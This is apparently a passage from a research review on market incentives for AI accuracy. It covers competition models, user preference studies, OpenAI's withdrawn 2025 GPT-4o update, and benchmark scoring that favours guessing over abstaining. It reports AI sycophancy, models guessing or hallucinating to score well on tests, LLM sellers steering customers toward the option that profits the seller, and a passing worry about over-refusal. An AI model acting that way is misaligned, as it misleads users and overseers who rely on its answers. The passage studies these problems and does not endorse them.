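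In the example with 20% comprehension, liability has to reach about 0.1 per user before any positive fixed cost is worth paying. At 0.3, enough to cancel the whole difference in running costs, F_H rises to about 0.07 and F_L to about 0.10. Both are well below the fixed costs that would be worth paying for society as a whole. Liability can go higher, but Zhang and colleagues warn that too much could keep new firms out and make AI systems refuse harmless requests. They suggest reducing liability for developers that meet certification requirements.

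Liability also works only if someone discovers the error and traces the harm to it. The model takes the expected payment as given, but a user who never learns that an answer was wrong won't sue over it. Liability is therefore a better substitute for comparing products before buying than for discovering errors afterwards.

A minimum standard would ban the ordinary model and make both developers reliable. Society would gain v − ℓ − c and pay the fixed cost F twice, so the standard is worth having if 2F is less than v − ℓ − c, which in the example means F is below 0.5. With 20% comprehension, the standard is also better than having one reliable developer for any F in that range, because a single reliable developer would serve only about half of users. With 80% comprehension, one reliable developer is better than two once F passes about 0.39.

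These calculations treat all uses alike. Zhang and colleagues think a standard suits fields such as medicine and legal compliance, where nearly every user has a lot at stake, but would be too blunt for brainstorming or casual drafting. A regulator would also have to measure reliability, which users already find difficult.

### Models in which rivalry helps

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) reach a much more hopeful conclusion in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They study AI providers whose goals differ from the user's, perhaps greatly, and show that competition can give the user almost the same result as a single provider with exactly the user's goals.

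One of the paper's examples is a doctor who can consult medical AI systems sponsored by drug companies. In a simple version with two companies, each wants patients to recover, but also gains when the doctor prescribes its own drug and loses the same amount when the doctor prescribes its rival's. The biases cancel, so the average of the two companies' goals is the doctor's goal. If the doctor uses company A's system, which recommends A's drug too often, company B can offer an unbiased system, and the doctor will switch to it. Patients do better and A sells less, so B gains on both counts. The market can settle only when no company can gain by offering the doctor a better system.

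The general result holds even if the biases cancel only approximately. Suppose some weighted average of the providers' goals stays within ε of the user's goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the user tries every provider and picks the best. In equilibrium, the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned provider. Nobody has to know the weights. Collina and colleagues prove similar results for a user who consults all the providers before each decision, but these need further conditions on what the user and the AIs know.

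To test whether real goals average out in this way, they had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, representing the user, and under 100 rewordings of it, representing imperfect AIs. The best weighted combination of the 100 sets of ratings had about 52% less squared error than the best single set. For films, with average human ratings as the target, the reduction was about 75%. The weights matter, since a plain average did worse on films than the best single AI. In simulated markets with up to six providers, users always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and in most cases much of the gain came from adding a second provider.

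Collina and colleagues make a good argument that rivals can discipline a biased adviser, but it applies poorly to developer effort. The providers in their model care about what the user does and spend nothing to be accurate. Real developers all save money by making less effort, and no weighted average of providers can cancel a bias they all share. Collina and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume users make the best possible use of each AI and draw correct conclusions from what it tells them.

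In *A Market for Accuracy*, Einav and Rosenfeld (2025) assume that users are even better informed. Each user chooses a provider whose prediction is correct for them, picking at random if several are correct and choosing none if all are wrong. With two providers, a provider's market share is the average of its accuracy and the share of users for whom it alone is right.

A provider can therefore gain users by becoming less accurate. If two providers use the same model, which is right for 85% of people, each serves 42.5% and neither serves the other 15%. Suppose they switch to different models, each right for 80% of people, and every person gets a correct answer from at least one of them. Each provider then serves 50%, even though both are less accurate than before.

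Einav and Rosenfeld found the same pattern when they trained competing models on records of criminal defendants and on census data about income. The share of people for whom at least one provider was right rose by up to about 65% compared with a market where every provider used the most accurate model. In one market with three providers, the leader had 36% of users even though its predictions were right for fewer than half of all people. It had specialised in people whom the other two got wrong.

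With only two possible answers, however, one provider could always say yes and another always no, and everyone would have a correct provider. This would not help anyone who did not already know the answer. The assumption makes more sense for recommendations, an example Einav and Rosenfeld give, because a person may not know which song to look for but can recognise a good suggestion. They also suggest that reputation and hindsight could steer people to the right provider over time. They think the welfare gains depend on transparent models and well-informed choices, and expect real markets to fall short of both.

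### How better predictions can leave users worse off

The same assumption about users can make progress look harmful. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three providers and a yes-or-no question. The right answer is yes for 60% of users and no for 40%.

At first the providers can't tell users apart, so the most accurate single model answers yes to everyone and is wrong for 40% of them. If all three providers used this model, each would have a third of the market. A provider that switched to answering no would win the 40% of users for whom no is right, so one of them switches. Every user can then find a provider with the right answer, and the error rate after users choose is zero.

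Then the data improve, and the providers can sort users into two groups of equal size. Yes is the right answer for 40% of the first group and 80% of the second. The most accurate single model now answers no to the first group and yes to the second, and its error rate falls from 40% to 30%. In the first group, one provider still gives the minority's answer. In the second group, the minority is only 20%, less than the third of the group that a provider gets by agreeing with the others, so all three answer yes. No provider gives the right answer to that 20%, who make up 10% of all users. The error rate after users have chosen therefore rises from zero to 10%, even though the best single model has improved.

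With m providers, at least one will still offer a minority answer only if that answer is right for more than 1/m of a group. Jagadeesan and colleagues found similar reversals in simulations with image-recognition models.

The reversal depends on users knowing which provider is right. If the three providers kept the same predictions but users picked among them at random, better data would lower the error rate from about 47% to 33%. But each provider would then have a third of the market whatever it predicted, so none would have a commercial reason to be accurate.

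*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) finds a similar problem when platforms choose which developers' models to offer. In its example, half of users get a score of 0.90 from one model, and the other half get 0.80 from another. Two platforms each offer one of the models, and average quality is 0.85. A third model then appears that serves both groups fairly well. Both platforms adopt it, and average quality falls to 0.84. In simulations with image generators, adding platforms improved results for users, but never to the best possible level. This paper, too, assumes that users always know which platform suits them best.

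### Price competition and fine-tuning

Many users reach an AI model through another company's product. For instance, a legal-software firm may fine-tune a large developer's general model by training it further on legal data. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) model one developer that supplies two such firms. The firms pay the developer for fine-tuning and for each use of the model. They first decide how much data to use, which determines quality, and then set their prices.

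The model has separate measures for how strongly customers respond to differences in price and in quality between the two firms. If the developer's charges stay the same, stronger price competition makes the firms fine-tune less, because they have to lower their prices and so earn less from each customer they win through better quality. Stronger quality competition makes them fine-tune more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer charges 0.1 per unit of fine-tuning data, that preparing V units costs a firm V², and that the charge for using the model equals the general model's quality. With no competition between the firms, each uses about 0.27 units of data. Raising the strength of price competition to 1 reduces that amount to 0.16, and then raising quality competition to 1 as well increases it to 0.38.

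When price competition reduces demand for fine-tuning, the developer charges less for it, which restores some of the lost quality. If computing and data preparation are both cheap, stronger price competition still lowers quality so much that consumers are worse off despite lower prices, but they gain if either is expensive enough. Falling computing costs could therefore make price competition start to harm consumers. Quality competition always benefits consumers in this model.

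Qian and colleagues find that stronger quality competition lowers the profits of the firms that sell to consumers and raises those of the developer, so sellers have a reason to oppose policies that make quality easier to compare. They also assume that customers can see quality well enough to respond to it. But customers of a legal assistant that invents citations may respond to speed and fluency instead, and the firms would then compete on those.

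### What users have to know

These models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what users know. In the models of Einav and Rosenfeld and of Jagadeesan and colleagues, users know which provider is right about their own question. In the model of Qian and colleagues, users only need to know how good each product is on average for their purposes. The same is true of users who pick one provider in the model of Collina and colleagues. In the duopoly of Zhang and colleagues, only some users know this average quality, and the market gets worse as the group who don't know it grows.

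A lawyer could learn from published test results how good each chatbot is on average, but not which one is right about a particular case. Outside testing could therefore bring a market closer to one in which users sensibly pick the best provider. For every user to go straight to a correct answer, someone would still have to check the individual answers.

Information may also fail to create a working market. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports experiments on credence goods in which language models played both the expert sellers and their customers.

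In one version, customers could verify which treatment they had received. In theory, this lets sellers commit to honesty through their prices. Most sellers instead set prices that made the cheaper treatment more profitable, and no customer approached a seller. Competition did not appear to discipline the sellers either. Artificial agents may behave differently from people, but earlier experiments with human participants also found that verification often failed to keep a market going.

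Another approach is to let a platform judge quality. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) proposes an auction in which AI providers report the quality they can deliver for a task, and the platform can check their answers so that they don't profit from exaggerating. In *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026), providers bid to answer users' questions, and the platform looks for the best price among providers that are good enough. Users pay for the trial questions this search requires. Both designs spare users from judging quality, provided the platform can judge it accurately. The researchers tested them with simulated providers on benchmark questions with reference answers, and left open-ended questions without such answers to future work.

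## What users and organisations reward in practice

The more hopeful models of competition assume that customers respond to quality. Most evidence on what people respond to comes from ratings and votes they give right after reading an answer. Developers use this feedback to train models and decide which versions to release, so it affects accuracy even when users pay nothing.

### Flattery and warmth

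Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with users, praise them or give way when they object sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a personal dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to either endorse or criticise their conduct.

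Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. They trusted the flattering chatbot more and often described it as "objective" or "fair". They also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise.

Users can't look up the right answer to a personal quarrel, so these results don't show that people prefer false facts. The experiments also compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral option. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included one. 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which to continue with. They chose the flattering one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say that it understood them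 best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice, so some users seem to want an adviser who disagrees with them.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured accuracy as well as approval. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy first, one to flatter mildly, one to flatter strongly, and a default version with no such instructions. All four scored between 53% and 54% on ordinary test questions. On another test, in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the default 60% and the most flattering version 9%.

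Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. The accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. The most flattering version scored about the same as the default, so neither its extra flattery nor its collapse under pressure made much difference to its ratings. Participants had little chance to notice that collapse because they were discussing opinions rather than facts. Naveed and Fain point out that people may have disliked the way the accuracy-first version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. If so, a developer could close much of the gap by making that version disagree more tactfully.

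Friendliness also affects whether people accept factual answers. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, half the participants saw the chatbot's answers with emojis and a cheerful opening added but the content unchanged. When the answer was wrong, the friendly version roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with it, after allowing for differences such as trust in chatbots. The estimated effect on right answers was nearly as large, though it fell just short of statistical significance. Warmth therefore seems to make people more likely to agree with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong.

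### Length, layout and citations

Larger samples come from arenas, websites where a user asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models by their wins and losses. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. It compared answers that differed by one standard deviation in a single feature, holding constant the other measured features and the models that wrote the answers. The odds of winning were 11% higher for answers with more bold text, 8% higher for longer answers and 17% higher for answers with more varied vocabulary.

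These effects are small for any one vote. In an otherwise even contest, 11% higher odds raise the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%. But some models use far more bold text than others in every answer, and the differences add up. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for presentation, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places.

Across 38 models, the unadjusted arena ranking still had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability that does not use arena votes. Adjusting for presentation did not raise the correlation, perhaps because better models also lay out their answers better. Voters can evidently recognise a more capable model, but capability includes much besides factual accuracy.

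Answers that cite sources allow a closer test of whether voters care about accuracy. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 20,832 votes from researchers on answers to questions about scientific literature. Both used language models to judge whether the cited sources supported the answers. The figures below show how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning. Zero means no association, and a negative figure means the feature was associated with losing.

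| Feature of the answer | Search Arena (general users) | SciArena (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that support the answer | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Citations that don't support it | 0.273 | −0.154 |
| Total number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

General users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones, as might be expected since they seldom open them. The researchers rewarded good citations and punished bad ones, as an informed minority should, but they also rewarded longer answers about as much as well-supported citations.

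Expertise may not fully explain the difference. The first 102 researchers on SciArena had an hour's training before voting, and the site removed bold text and bullet points. The two teams also sorted citations slightly differently, since SciArena's figure for bad citations includes those that contradict the answer. Both sets of figures are correlations, so they can't prove that the citations affected the votes.

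Ordinary people punish faults they can see. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges marked down answers whose citations did not match the list of references below, a fault readers can spot without opening a source. In a small test in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators compared pairs of answers with the background material in front of them. They rated 39 of 96 pairs equally good and preferred the answer with the higher correctness score in 41 of the other 57 (72%). This figure is rough because a language model assigned the scores and each annotator judged only 12 pairs.

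Length also affects whether people notice a mistake. In the experiment in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants correctly rejected an estimated 54% of wrong answers of medium length, but only 25% of short ones and 31% of long ones. A developer that lengthened its answers to win votes could therefore make its errors harder to find.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the mistake.

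Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and adjusting the model to produce more like those that score well. For one update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But the company had no launch test for flattery, its standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the update.

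The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained that ChatGPT was praising nearly any idea, however impractical or harmful. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that AI experts and former executives were also increasingly concerned. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

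This case is encouraging for the view that a vocal minority can protect everyone. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million at the time, and most of them can't have complained. They all got the correction because they were using the same model. It took less than a week and needed no regulator or lawsuit. OpenAI thanked the users who had spoken up, but its account doesn't make clear how much their complaints added to what its own monitoring had found.

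But users' ratings had helped cause the fault, and it was easy to notice. Anyone can see that a chatbot has praised a terrible business plan, and a screenshot is enough to convince others. Invented legal citations look real, so a similar rise in them might have drawn no complaints over a weekend.

Complaints also seem to have removed only the most excessive agreement with users. In tests by Naveed and Fain, the default version of GPT-5.4-mini, a later OpenAI model, still sided with the user's stated opinion 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of questions where an impartial model would do so about half the time. Users rated this version highly.

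The scandal over flattery may have done more for accuracy by changing OpenAI's internal rules. Until then, the company had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to decide whether to release a model. Afterwards it promised to treat hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests looked good. This commitment covered errors that few users would have noticed for themselves.

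### From approval to revenue

None of these studies measured whether people paid for a chatbot, cancelled a subscription or moved to a rival. Cheng and colleagues asked participants whether they would return, which is weaker evidence than whether they did. OpenAI withdrew its update too quickly for the episode to show whether customers would have left, and it published no figures on cancellations. This evidence therefore can't establish whether accuracy raises demand.

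It would be hard to tell from market data whether users reward accuracy. A chatbot that scores well on factual tests might have many users because its developer is large, its app is convenient or it comes with software people already have. A more accurate model might cost more because it also writes better code or is more expensive to run. Customers switching after a widely reported error would be better evidence, provided nothing else about the product or its rivals changed at the same time.

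The best test of whether users reward accuracy would be for a developer to give random groups of customers more and less accurate versions of the same chatbot and record who was still subscribing a year later. Developers are well placed to do this. OpenAI already compares new versions on small groups of users by their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. But users will react to an agreeable tone much sooner than to a wrong answer whose consequences appear months later, so a test that lasts days or weeks can miss the effect of the wrong answer.

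If accuracy makes a chatbot less pleasant, more users have to check its answers before the developer has a financial reason to keep it accurate. In the earlier example, a developer with a million subscribers made $12 million a month before spending $3 million on accuracy. Cutting that spending raised its profit if fewer than 25% of subscribers would leave. Suppose the accurate version also contradicts people more often, and 5% of subscribers leave for a more flattering rival. The developer's monthly profit falls from $9 million to $8.4 million. Cutting the accuracy work would win those subscribers back, so it would now raise profit if fewer than 30% of the million would leave because of the errors. The 5% is invented, and much accuracy work, such as correcting training data, need not change a chatbot's tone.

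### Organisations that test before buying

Companies, hospitals and law firms have better reasons than most individuals to compare products on accuracy. They may have to pay for the consequences of an error, they employ people who can recognise one, and they can spread the cost of a test over thousands of users. A law firm could test several systems before signing a contract by asking them questions from old cases, where its lawyers already know the answers.

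SciArena gives some idea of what such a buyer might learn, since its voters were specialists judging answers to questions in their own fields. The leading model differed between disciplines, so a hospital that relied on the overall ranking might not choose the best system for medicine. Organisations may well be the real informed minority, but the studies above don't show this, because none measured how many organisations test models on their own tasks, what they test or how often the results change their decision.

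A private test also has to be fairly large to be useful. Suppose one system gets 4% of a firm's questions wrong and another gets 8% wrong. On 100 questions, the firm should expect about four errors from the first and eight from the second. But two equally good systems, each with a 6% error rate, would differ by at least four errors more than a quarter of the time, so the firm couldn't be confident that it had found the better one. On 1,000 questions, the expected gap would be about 40 errors, and two equally good systems would almost never differ by that much.

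Ten firms with 100 questions each could get the same precision by pooling their results, but each has reasons not to. The questions may contain clients' secrets, and a firm that has paid its lawyers to mark the answers gains little by giving the results to competitors. Organisations therefore face the same free-riding problem as individual shoppers. Unpublished results can still put pressure on a developer that loses a large contract because of them, but they don't help anyone else choose.

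A firm's test results also depend on what the firm measures. If it asks employees which assistant they liked best, the results will favour answers that are long or agree with the user, as in the arenas. The firm can avoid this only by comparing the assistants' answers with known correct ones or by having specialists check them against the sources.

How much other users benefit depends on how the developer responds. Suppose organisations provide 40% of its revenue, and two-thirds of that comes from organisations that test carefully and would leave if accuracy fell. The developer would risk about 27% of its revenue by cutting accuracy, just over the 25% threshold. If everyone uses the same model, the other customers benefit from its accuracy without checking anything.

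A developer could sell organisations a separate service that spends more computation on each answer or links to a legal database, and cut accuracy in the consumer version without risking its income from organisations. It has less reason to keep better training data out of the consumer version, because the data costs little to reuse. Demand from organisations is therefore more likely to improve the training of the model both versions share than how thoroughly it processes each consumer's question.

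Even a shared model would improve mainly on the tasks that organisations test, such as questions about drug doses or lending rules. Few organisations have much reason to test advice about a quarrel with a friend.

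## What a benchmark score rewards: correct answers, guesses and abstentions

Most benchmarks mark answers against a key, so a model gains little by flattering the examiner or adding bold text. But benchmarks usually give no credit for abstaining, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge. Even a test with good questions, no leaks and honest examiners can therefore favour models that make things up.

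### Why guessing pays

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and each can reliably answer 50. The first abstains on the rest. The second guesses, getting five more right and 45 wrong. Most leaderboards would rank the second model higher, by 55% to 50%, although a user who didn't check the answers would be misled 45 times by the second model and never by the first.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. The paper compares models to students who guess in an exam. Developers use such scores to choose training data, designs and methods, so over time the scoring rule affects how models behave.

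Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

The remedy is negative marking, which many human exams use. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention scores 0. If a model is right with probability p, answering has an expected score of p − L(1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants models to answer only when their confidence is above a threshold t should set the penalty at t/(1 − t).

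For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. At 90% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.6 points. At 60% confidence, the expected score is −0.6, so the model should abstain. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for a threshold of 90%. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 points per 100 questions on SimpleQA and o4-mini scores −56.2, which reverses their ranking.

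Better training data can't remove the need to abstain. Language models first learn to predict the next word in a collection of text, and Kalai and colleagues show that this produces errors even if every sentence in it is true. Facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, are the hardest. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because the text repeats them often.

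Later training can teach a model to say when it doesn't know, but this doesn't always work. The 2025 preprint of *Why language models hallucinate* describes asking an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Which benchmarks credit abstention

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used in four influential leaderboards and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams with no "I don't know" option. SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real software problems, gives a faulty repair the same score as an admission of uncertainty. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, ranks models by the share they answer correctly.

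The exception was WildBench, in which language models mark replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an invented answer.

Some benchmarks reward abstention, but they rarely appear on the main leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues doubt that more hallucination tests would help much, because a model trained to abstain would score higher on those tests but lower on nearly all the others. They would rather change the scoring of the benchmarks that developers already care about.

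### Stating the penalty in the question

No single penalty for errors suits every use, because a wrong weight limit for a lift does more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", in which the examiner states in each question how errors and abstentions will be scored. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

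They tested the idea with a simple safeguard against hallucination. The model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. The table shows SimpleQA scores without and with the safeguard. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Accuracy, scoring stated | Net score, scoring stated |
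|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 71% → 73% | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 50% → 51% | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 49% → 51% | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 46% → 47% | 14 → 17 |

Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer that added it would fall in the rankings. With open rubrics, it raises every score. The gain in accuracy is less surprising given that, when the question said abstaining earned nothing, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

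The experiment also showed that models judge their own knowledge poorly. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered.

A model could do well on open rubrics at every stated penalty and still guess freely when a question doesn't mention one. This matters for people who don't check answers because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. To discourage such guessing, a benchmark has to penalise errors without announcing the exact penalty, and someone has to decide how large the penalty should be.

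### How AA-Omniscience keeps score

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes rankings, released a benchmark of this kind in November 2025. The benchmark, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The company used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write the questions from authoritative sources and to filter out those that were ambiguous or too easy. One question is which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case. Models have to answer from memory, without web search, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

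Another model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of each, the benchmark reports three measures:

- Accuracy is c/(c + p + i + a), the share of all questions the model gets right.
- The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, is 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a). It runs from −100 to 100 and has a penalty of 1 for each error, so answering pays only above 50% confidence.
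- The hallucination rate is i/(p + i + a), the share of questions the model fails to get right on which it gives a wrong answer.

At launch, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. The other 33 would have ranked higher by refusing every question, which scores zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a penalty of 0.5 might be better. In practice, even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions.

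The hallucination rate is easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each take 100 questions, with no partly correct answers:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30/60 = 50% | 10 |
| Model B | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30/40 = 75% | 30 |

Each model would mislead a trusting user 30 times, but B has a much higher hallucination rate because it answers more questions correctly and so abstains on fewer. B's answers are also more reliable, with a third of them wrong compared with 43% of A's. The hallucination rate measures how a model behaves on questions it can't answer correctly. A user choosing a chatbot also needs to know how often those questions come up.

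The rate depends heavily on the questions too. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test of 57 models on 200 invented species of microbe, in which the models could reply that a species was unknown. GPT-5 did so 97.5% of the time. On AA-Omniscience, with high reasoning effort, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on about four-fifths of the questions it didn't get right. An invented species may be easier for a model to recognise as unknown than a real fact it has only partly learned.

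### Which model comes first

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the questions with a set of 3,000. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had published, corrected others and added new ones. Scores on this set, version 1.1, are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

A different model now leads on each of the three measures, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Argon's net score is outside the top three, which implies it gets fewer than half the questions right.

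Claude Fable 5.1's net score is 46, so it must get about 22% of all questions wrong, and its hallucination rate must be about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. The better choice depends on how much harm an error does:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
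| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |

Carbon has the better net score once a wrong answer does a little more than half as much harm as a right one does good. A user who checks every answer might reasonably prefer Fable, since checking would catch many of its extra errors, but someone who never checks would usually be better off with Carbon. The comparison assumes that neither model would behave differently if told the penalty.

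Many buyers will see only a single overall ranking. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the company's Intelligence Index, with accuracy counting for 10% and the hallucination rate for 5%. This weighting discourages guessing. For example, if a model gets half the questions right and a quarter wrong, and abstains on the rest, guessing on one more question raises its expected index score only if the guess is more than about two-thirds likely to be right.

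The formula can also lower a model's score when it gives more right answers. On the rounded figures above, if Claude Fable 5.1 correctly answered an additional 1% of questions, all ones where it now abstains, its contribution from AA-Omniscience would fall from 8.36 points to 8.35. Its accuracy would rise, but so would its hallucination rate, because its errors would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The net score doesn't have this fault, because every extra right answer raises it.

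Penalising wrong answers suits some tasks better than others. When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* (2025), it argued that a model should never make up facts, but that in coding an attempt that might fail can still be useful.

### Whether publishing the scores changed the models

At launch, the best net score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, and the lowest hallucination rate was 26%. A year later, the best net score was 54 and the lowest hallucination rate was 4%, on questions chosen to be harder. If publishing the scores caused this improvement, it would be a good example of outside testing improving models in a way that users' own checks do not.

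Much of the improvement came from models knowing more. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right with a hallucination rate of 48%. If it had known enough to get 59% right, like Gemini 4 Carbon, and kept the same hallucination rate, its net score would have risen to about 39. Cutting the rate to 11% as well would have added the last 15 points. If the rate were cut first, each change would contribute about half the gain. The split is rough because it compares different developers' models on different questions, but greater knowledge accounts for at least half of the gain either way. General ability also rose quickly elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports a gain of 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam.

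A better test is to follow each developer's models over time. In the figures below, those for Claude 4.1 Opus come from the launch paper, those for the two newest models from the version 1.1 page, and the rest from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page as it stood in March 2026. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Developer and model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
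|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 39% | 53% | 87% |
| Google: Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 56% | 40% | 91% |
| Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.0 | 55% | 22% | 50% |
| Google: Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% |
| OpenAI: GPT-5 | 1.0 | 41% | 49% | 82% |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.1 | 1.0 | 38% | 32% | 51% |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.0 | 52% | 42% | 87% |
| Anthropic: Claude 4.1 Opus | 1.0 | 36% | 31% | 48% |
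| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0 | 46% | 33% | 61% |
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% |

Google's models are the best evidence that developers changed course. Gemini 3.1 Pro got almost the same number of questions right as Gemini 3 Pro on the same question set, but its share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 22%. Greater knowledge can't explain that drop, so the newer model must have abstained or given a partial answer in many cases where the older one guessed wrongly.

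OpenAI's hallucination rate, by contrast, rose after GPT-5.1. GPT-5.3 Codex is a specialised coding model, so the comparison isn't exact, but the general model GPT-5.2 also had a hallucination rate of 80% at its highest reasoning setting. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, two days after *Nature* published the paper by Kalai and colleagues, set a new accuracy record of 57% on the benchmark, with a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. Anthropic's hallucination rate rose as well, although its newest model answers a smaller share of questions wrongly than Claude 4.1 Opus did. As with models A and B, the rate rose partly because the newer model answers more questions correctly.

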